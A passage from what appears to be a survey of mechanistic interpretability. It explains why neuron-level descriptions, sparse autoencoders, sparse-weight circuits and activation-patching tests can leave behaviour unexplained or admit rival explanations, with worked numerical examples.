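Suppose an agent describes a neuron as "active on references to Colorado", and the description passes all of Tigges and colleagues' tests. The description covers when the neuron is strongly active, but it doesn't include a formula for how strongly or explain what the many weaker activations do. A formula exists, since the neuron's weights g and u determine its activation exactly, but g and u read from the residual stream. If features overlap there, as Linsefors expects, working out why g·x is high for Colorado means separating the signal from the interference of everything else in the stream. Superposition would then still be a problem in the connections between neurons, even if the neurons themselves were readable.

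One can do some of this by tracing which earlier neurons contribute to g·x and u·x, as Tigges and colleagues did to find the modes. A complete explanation would also bound the contributions that the trace leaves out. The neuron's output is similarly hard to explain. Apart from the strength, the neuron adds the same vector w in its Colorado and tornado modes, so a later neuron that treats the two cases differently must get the difference from somewhere else, which a description of the Colorado neuron alone can't explain.

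The range and the error need a different experiment. The 73% comes from replacing one neuron's activations at a time while the rest of the model runs normally. Errors that are harmless individually may add up when researchers replace a whole layer, as the two partial accounts of the bracket checker scored lower together than either did alone.

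## Behaviour spread over many small contributions

Researchers might be unable to explain a language model's answers even if they could describe every neuron in it. Each neuron adds one term to a sum, and the score for the next token may depend on thousands of terms that are too small to matter individually. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes a mild case, in which several independent mechanisms each add to the score for the right answer when a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of".

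Good descriptions of individual neurons don't guarantee a good description of their combined effect. Suppose that 10,000 neurons each add 0.001 to a score, for a total of 10, and that the description of each neuron is wrong by 20%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the predicted total is typically off by √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, or 0.2%. If the errors all have the same sign, the predicted total is off by 2, or 20%. Nobody could tell these two cases apart by testing one neuron at a time.

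### More neurons per token in larger models

Tigges and colleagues counted how many strong activations one language model needs. In November 2026, inneratom-ai repeated the count for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measures the smallest share of neurons a model can keep at each token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%. Seventeen of the models are dense, meaning every token passes through all their neurons.

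| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed falls as models get larger in all four families. In Gemma 3, it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed grows about 20-fold (36 × 21.5/37.9). The increases in the table are not directly comparable across families, because the largest Gemma model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, while the largest Granite model has only four times as many. In every family, the number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

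These counts probably overstate how many neurons a particular answer depends on. The test selects neurons by how strongly they activate rather than by their effect on the output, so a better selection method might need fewer. Transluce used only about 100 neurons to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. However, a 2.9% rise in loss can be equivalent to cutting a good model's training compute by more than half, and a stricter limit on the rise would require more neurons.

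The other six models are mixtures of experts, whose routers can make neurons look more selective than they are. Their results also depend on how one counts the neurons. For the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share of active neurons needed is about 18% under their rule but 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. The larger of two Granite mixture-of-experts models needed more neurons per token, mostly because it has more layers.

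### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as the sum of a few directions from its dictionary. If the activation instead consists of many small contributions, this sum will leave some of it out. OpenAI's researchers found that the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, but levels off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark investigated this remaining error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

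For an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, the error is e = x − x̂. They looked for the matrix B that brings Bx as close as possible to e. Part of the error should be predictable in this way if the dictionary merely lacks some features. Suppose that

x = su + tv,

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the dictionary contains only u. The error is then tv, and a matrix can compute it exactly, as (v·x)v. If the error depended on the product of s and t, no matrix could.

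The matrix predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues call the rest of the error nonlinear. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, with the number of active entries held fixed, it made up a roughly constant share of the activation's variance regardless of dictionary size. A larger dictionary reduced only the linear part. In some other layers, the nonlinear part also shrank a little. Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

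The researchers also trained a new dictionary on each part. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret. Because these differences are small, they are only modest evidence that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a dictionary could learn.

Attempts to recover the missing part have had limited success. A better algorithm for choosing dictionary entries reduced the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Dictionaries trained on earlier parts of the model predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that dictionaries trained only on clinical text leave a smaller error on such text, and that less of this error is linear. Training on a narrower range of inputs thus seems to recover features that a general dictionary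 misses, but not the nonlinear remainder.

Even the predictable half of the error is unexplained. The matrix B has millions of entries, and multiplying by it doesn't show what the missing features represent.

The usual measure can also make the remainder look much smaller than it is. In some models, nearly all the variance lies along one direction, which a dictionary reconstructs almost perfectly. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

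unexplained share of everything else ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w).

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained. The second unexplained share is about 890 times the first, so this direction must account for about 99.9% of the variance. Across the models tested, dictionaries with 64 active entries left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained. Adding a bypass around the dictionary reduced this error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models.

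This remainder does not prove that activations contain many small contributions. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the remainder may come from a dense component that no short sum of directions can capture, but dictionaries may also miss rare features or fit the data badly. The survey describes the cause of the levelling-off in error as unresolved.

### Facts without a rule

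Some of what a network computes may have no short description. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to work out how Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, looks up which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For two-token names, they narrowed the search to five MLP layers. These layers receive the sum of a vector for the first name and one for the surname, and their output gives the right sport 86% of the time.

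The layers can't treat a person's first name and surname separately. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a neuron that only adds a contribution from the first name to one from the surname can't be active for both players without also being active for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Similarly, no single unit can detect directly from two numbers that their sum is 5.

The simplest solution would be for individual neurons to recognise whole names. If m is 1 when the first name is Michael and j is 1 when the surname is Jordan, then

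ReLU(m + j − 1)

is active only for Michael Jordan. Such a neuron could supply everything the model knows about him at once. But when the researchers ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.

They also measured how much more active a neuron is on a full name than the two names separately would suggest:

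a(both names) − a(first name only) − a(surname only) + a(neither).

This is 1 for the neuron above and 0 for one that only adds the two contributions. In the neurons that directly affected the answer, the neuron's own activation function typically produced only about 23% of this excess. The rest came from earlier layers, so recognising the name must involve several layers.

The researchers then considered a two-stage process in which early layers scramble each name into a vector unrelated to those of similar names, and later layers look up the sport. The layers' outputs lost much of the additive structure, as this hypothesis predicts. But it also predicts that a probe for the sport would do no better than chance in the scrambling layers, and the probe instead improved steadily from layer to layer. A mixture of the two stages remains possible, and the researchers found that version very hard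 to refute.

They did find one readable neuron. It was more active on a random baseball player than on a random athlete from another sport 89% of the time. Removing it raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it was also active on the word "External" in "External Links" on Wikipedia pages.

The researchers think they mostly failed to reverse-engineer the layers. In hindsight, this did not surprise them, because a name usually gives little indication of a person's sport, and one athlete's sport does not follow from another's. A network that has to memorise unrelated facts has no general method for researchers to discover. They also found no readable intermediate steps in small networks they trained to memorise random labels for pairs of whole numbers.

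### Casper's two challenges

In the same year, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper published two trained networks and challenged others to recover the secret rules used to label their training data. The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Two researchers found that it compares each image with one specific picture of a 1 and with the negative of that picture. Images that clearly resemble either go in one class, and the rest go in the other. Their formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. Under causal scrubbing, the network kept 93–94% of its original answers.

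The second network was a transformer that labelled pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 as true or false. The same two researchers argued that recovering its rule from the weights was impractical, because the network seemed to label each pair by interpolating between nearby training examples. Casper accepted this as a solution, but with a qualification.

Another researcher later found more structure. When the 12,769 answers are arranged in a grid, each row follows one of six patterns, such as all true, or false up to some point and true after it. Four of the network's 1,024 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce 98.7% of its answers. Each neuron contributes one answer across part or all of a row, and the sum of these contributions produces the patterns. Exactly where the answer changes was only partly explained. The network made no mistakes in rows with a single answer, some in rows with one change,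 and usually more in rows with two. It may use an understandable method for the patterns and interpolation for the boundaries, so the first verdict was at least too pessimistic.

### Can a long list be an explanation?

A list explains something about a network if it is shorter than the full set of answers it replaces. Listing every answer of Casper's second network takes 12,769 bits. Listing a pattern and up to two boundaries for each row takes at most about 16 bits per row, or 1,800 bits in total. The second list is seven times shorter, so it captures real structure, although the secret rule is shorter still.

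No such saving is possible for the athletes. If the three sports are equally common, recording each athlete's sport takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so 1,500 athletes take about 2,400 bits. By surprise accounting, such a list is therefore no better than no explanation. For a reader who already has an encyclopaedia, it is much shorter to say that the model usually gives the athlete's real sport.

Both descriptions cover what the five layers output but not how the weights produce it, and listing more facts would not explain that. If each athlete had a separate neuron, a long list matching neurons to names would be an adequate explanation, and anyone could check each entry. But the layers spread the facts over many shared neurons, and nobody can identify the weights that store Tim Duncan's sport.

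Researchers at Google DeepMind suggest treating these early layers as a black box that supplies facts, and studying how later layers use them. This is a sensible way to study a behaviour, but an explanation of a later feature would then be complete only from the point where the facts become available.

### Training with fewer connections

Networks might spread their computations because they have to, or because ordinary training does nothing to discourage it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels, which are the individual numbers in the residual stream.

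The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two completions. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which means giving the right completion a probability of about 86%. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights, or edges, between its parts. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

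Part of this difference is automatic, because a model with few nonzero weights has few edges to count. But Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted neurons and channels instead and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models had smaller circuits. Ordinary training therefore seems to spread computations more widely than these tasks require.

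### The string-closing circuit in full

The circuit that closes a Python string with the right type of quotation mark has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and nine edges. One of its two neurons is positive on any opening quotation mark. The other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. There, a positive value raises the score for a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score for a single one.

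Suppose the head gives the opening mark an attention score of 5 and each of ten other tokens a score of 0. The mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 94%, of the attention. If the second neuron's output is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head writes 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single mark, and the sign determines the answer.

This explanation covers when the features are active, how the weights compute them and what they do on the task, but it covers less of what they do elsewhere. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges between the rest of the model and the two neurons and attention channels. Some of the nodes have the same meaning in all the training text, but others do not. The explanation also treats the signal that starts the search for a quotation mark as constant. Holding that signal constant over all the training text did about 18% as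 much damage as removing it, so the simplification is good but not exact.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and another head checks whether the average is above a threshold. For example, two opening brackets among five tokens give an average of 0.4, and one gives 0.2, so a threshold of 0.3 would separate the nested list from the flat one. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the model should wrongly close it with one bracket.

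Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full sparse model makes this mistake on long lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the explanation predicted an error even in models that the researchers had not analysed. But the bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the researchers left out other parts with another 1,217 edges.

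### The cost in capability

Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same produces smaller circuits and better predictions. These tasks therefore don't require a computation to be spread over many weights, but spreading it does seem to use a limited number of parameters efficiently.

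Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Much of this is due to hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second when multiplying dense matrices, but only about 60 trillion on other work. Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the extra compute "a terrible cost" of making sure that a model has few interactions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still describes such models as difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

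A sparse model might still help explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a set of translations between its activations and those of an ordinary four-layer model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This shows that the ordinary model responds to a corresponding signal, but not that it computes the signal in the same way.

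### Tests of the sparse circuits in 2026

A search for a small circuit can find one that the full model does not use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of only about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten nodes. A commenter pointed out that someone who can choose which parts of a large network to remove can leave errors that cancel in exactly the right way. A network with many small contributions offers many such choices.

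In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people, one male and one female. Many of the circuits seemed to choose whichever pronoun did not fit the second person, which works only if the two people differ in gender. When both had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, but that the sparse training may not be. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

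Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight, recorded the positions where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to describe those positions. They then tested the program on new text by restoring the weight only at the positions the program selected. The program passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%, and the program selected no more than half of all positions.

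| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model for Python | 15.0% |
| Sparse model for simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model for simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two models for simple stories have the same design, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. One weight in the sparse model mattered mainly near words such as "called" and "shouted". About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had a reliable description. These descriptions cover when a weight matters rather than what it contributes, and most of the nonzero weights in even the best model had no reliable description.

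## Rival explanations that pass the same tests

A search for a small circuit can also find several that do the same task equally well, in which case passing the test does not show which explanation is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this ambiguity causes many of the field's unreliable findings. Part of its evidence comes from a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, who used networks small enough that they could list every circuit.

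### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, or "one or the other but not both". They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 made no mistakes.

An even simpler network, written by hand, shows how this can happen. Its inputs x and y are each 0 or 1, and it has four neurons:

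P = ReLU(x − y), Q = ReLU(y − x), R = ReLU(x + y), S = ReLU(x + y − 1).

It answers "yes" if P + Q + R − 2S is above 0.4.

| x | y | P | Q | R | S | P + Q | R − 2S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons P and Q give the right answers without R and S. A researcher who found P and Q would say that the network checks for x without y and for y without x. R and S also give the right answers alone, and a researcher who found them instead would say that the network checks for at least one input but not both. Six of the 16 possible selections of neurons make no mistakes. Preferring the smallest selection still leaves two candidates, P with Q and R with S, which have no neuron in common.

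Even after choosing a circuit, one has to decide what each neuron means. R takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If only 0 counts as "off", R computes "x or y", but if 1 also counts as "off", it computes "x and y". The second reading fails here because S also computes "x and y", and XOR can't be computed from "x and y" alone. But in the trained network, the 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

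The researchers also chose an algorithm first and then searched for it in the network. They tested two formulas for XOR by swapping activations, as in causal abstraction, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had only one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem, with 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

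These counts come partly from a lenient test, which checks only whether a circuit can do the task alone. Both pairs in the four-neuron network would fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2. If P and Q are removed from the whole network, it still works, but if they are removed from the circuit that contains only them, nothing is left. Stricter criteria can still leave rival circuits, though. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* shows that a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by the formal definitions and still contain a smaller circuit that is all three.

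### A map for any algorithm

To test an algorithm by swapping activations, researchers need a map that relates the activations to the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear maps, such as a rotation that isolates a few directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, one can find a perfect map from almost any network to any algorithm for the same task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

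- One could number all the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network does the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable, although some networks do lose information or cannot produce every output.

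The network that adds three numbers shows why the result holds. If it adds the first two numbers before adding the third, then replacing their sum in a run on 1, 2, 3 with the sum from a run on 4, 5, 6 changes 3 to 9, and the output should be 12. Since every input has its own activation, an unrestricted map can in effect look up both inputs, calculate 12, and choose an activation that makes the network output 12. The test then succeeds even if the network never adds the first two numbers separately.

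Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm's one variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order both times. With a flexible map, swapping this variable had the predicted effect 100% of the time, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own.

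One response is to restrict the map, and Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that a feature is encoded linearly. A linear map can still isolate a whole plane, such as the one that contains the weekday circle. But when a linear map fails, either the algorithm or the restriction to linear maps may be wrong. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the algorithm's variables poorly by the third layer, where flexible maps matched them almost perfectly. Sutter and colleagues say that their intuition favours linear maps but that they cannot justify it formally.

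Another defence is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. The flexible maps worked on new sentences but did badly when those sentences contained names absent from the maps' training data. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one from limited data and apply it to new cases.

### Findings in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this experiment and collects similar results from networks with random weights, which have no learned mechanism to find.

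The paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised copies of a network. If B is the number of copies and r is the number on which the method scores at least as well as on the trained network, then

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A low p means that random weights rarely produce a result this good.

The test changed the conclusions of three experiments with linear probes. The first trained probes to detect favourable film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies of BERT at any layer. Probes trained to identify parts of speech did better than probes on the random copies only at BERT's middle layers.

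The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The model's table of token vectors explained about 45% of the variance. Passing these vectors through random layers lowered the figure to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model's predictions were clearly better than those of the random ones, so training the layers does seem to add some information about location.

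Probes can succeed on random networks because random layers scramble the input without destroying the information in it. A review that contains "terrible" still produces different activations from one that contains "superb". A working probe is therefore poor evidence that training put information about sentiment into BERT, though the results don't show that BERT lacks this information.

A simpler test for circuits is to compare them with random sets of connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This shows that not just any set of that size would do. However, in the four-neuron network, the pair P and Q and the pair R and S would both outperform the other pairs, so this test isn't enough to choose between them.

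*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, repeating the whole search for important attention heads after exchanging the labels of paired examples. This also accounts for the chance that a long search finds something by luck. Even so, according to the paper, passing does not mean that the selected heads are unique or minimal. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues applied statistical tests to six published circuits. The circuits built into a model by hand behaved as a circuit should, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

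### Patching a dormant pathway

Activation patching can mislead even in a trained network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a chosen direction can change a model's answer by activating a normally dormant pathway.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 if the right answer is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John", but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, though a positive value would make the model answer "Mary". The activation is therefore (1, 0) for Mary and (−1, 0) for John, and neither neuron contributes to the answer. Now someone patches the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from a Mary sentence into a John sentence. The two activations differ by (2, 0), and the component of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), so the second neuron becomes active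 and the model answers "Mary".

Replacing both neurons with their values from the Mary sentence gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer, even though the patch along the diagonal seems to show that the diagonal carries the name. *An Interpretability Illusion for Activation Patching* reports the same contrast in the circuit for names. Patching a single direction in an MLP layer strongly affected the model's prediction, while patching the entire layer did not. Comparing the two patches is an easy way to catch this mistake.

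Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found by such patching can still help predict and control a model. That is a fair defence of using the method for steering, but a complete explanation has to describe what the network does without the patch.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

The choice of replacement values can also determine whether a circuit passes. Suppose all four inputs to the four-neuron network are equally common, and a researcher keeps P and Q but replaces the values of R and S.

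| Replacement for R and S | Accuracy of P and Q |
|---|---|
| Zero | 100% |
| Their values on a random input | 75% |
| Their average values | 50% |

The averages are 1 for R and 0.25 for S, which add 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to every total. This is above the threshold of 0.4, so the network always answers "yes". Random values add 1 to the total half of the time, which makes half of the "no" answers wrong.

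In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the scores of published circuits are also highly sensitive to such choices. They list six: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate parts or the connections between them, what values to substitute, at which tokens, whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to do this inside or outside the circuit. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. For example, the circuit for names specifies particular connections, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating whole heads.

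Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the circuit's task. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their average over similar sentences keeps whatever those sentences have in common, so the circuit doesn't need to supply it, whereas replacing them with zero removes that information too. Two faithfulness scores can therefore differ because they measure different things, and a score means little unless the researchers state how they measured it.

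### The search for the smallest circuit

One way to choose among several working circuits is to take the smallest, but finding it can be extremely hard. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small can form 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, different sets. That number alone doesn't make the problem hard, since a clever method may avoid checking most of the sets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether such a method can exist for networks made of MLP layers.

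Many versions of the problem of finding a smallest circuit provably have no efficient solution unless P = NP, which would mean that many other problems thought to be hard, including many in scheduling and logistics, can be solved efficiently. Finding the smallest local circuit, which only has to reproduce the network's output on one input, is already hard. A global circuit has to work on every input, so even checking a single candidate may be impractical. Settling for an approximately smallest circuit doesn't generally help, and many versions stay hard even if certain properties of the network or circuit are kept small.

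Suppose that five neurons feed six detectors, that a detector is active if at least one of its inputs is, and that the output requires all six detectors. Neuron A feeds detectors 1, 2 and 3, and B feeds 4, 5 and 6. C feeds 1 and 4, D feeds 2 and 5, and E feeds 3 and 6. On an input that activates all five neurons, A and B are enough to produce the output. But someone who tries removing neurons in alphabetical order will remove A and B, leaving C, D and E. None of these three can be removed, so this test doesn't reveal that a smaller circuit exists. With thousands of neurons and overlapping connections, finding the smallest circuit becomes the set cover problem, a standard example of a computationally hard problem.

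These worst-case results imply that any efficient method will fail on some networks, but those might be contrived ones that training never produces. Programs routinely solve large practical cases of other problems that are just as hard in the worst case, and Adolfi and colleagues show how to translate some circuit problems into better-understood ones that have good heuristics. Trained networks may have regularities that make the search easier, but nobody has proved this, so a circuit found by automatic search may be far from the smallest.

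Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier versions of the problem. One is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron it cannot work without. A program lists the neurons in any order and removes them from the front. The full network works and an empty one does not, so the program can repeatedly halve the range of possible removals until it finds a neuron whose removal breaks the circuit. For ten million neurons, this takes about 24 tests. The method is fast because it only has to find one necessary neuron. In the example, the order C, A, B, D, E gives a circuit of A, B, D and E. Without A, detector 1 would have no input, but D and E are unnecessary.

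A complete explanation has to account for every part that matters, which can be more than the smallest circuit that does the task. For the four-neuron network, it has to cover all four neurons, even though two would be enough.

### Ruling out rivals

Additional interventions can often separate explanations that the first test could not. If both inputs to the four-neuron network are set to 0 and P is forced to 1, the network outputs "yes". If only R and S mattered, it would output "no". Forcing R to 1 refutes the explanation based on P and Q in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the corresponding result for a network with two redundant copies of one input, and points out that adding tests never increases the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rivals. The swaps that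 Méloux and colleagues used were also interventions, and they still left 159 matches.

Testing predictions about new kinds of input takes less work. Such tests identified the flexible maps that worked only for familiar names. They also supported the explanation of the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model, which correctly predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. But a successful prediction counts against a rival explanation only if the rival predicts a different result.

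If several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison works for two descriptions of the same computation, such as the clock and pizza accounts of modular addition, which turned out to be closely related. It does not justify accepting an account that leaves out half of the neurons the network uses.

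The ambiguity is also smaller for a single feature than for a behaviour. If two rules each predict a neuron's activation to within 0.1 on every input in some range, their predictions differ by at most 0.2 in that range, however differently the rules are worded. Rival explanations can still differ on the steps that lead to the activation or on what the network does with it. In the four-neuron network, P equals ReLU(x − y), though researchers could still disagree about whether P matters to the answer.
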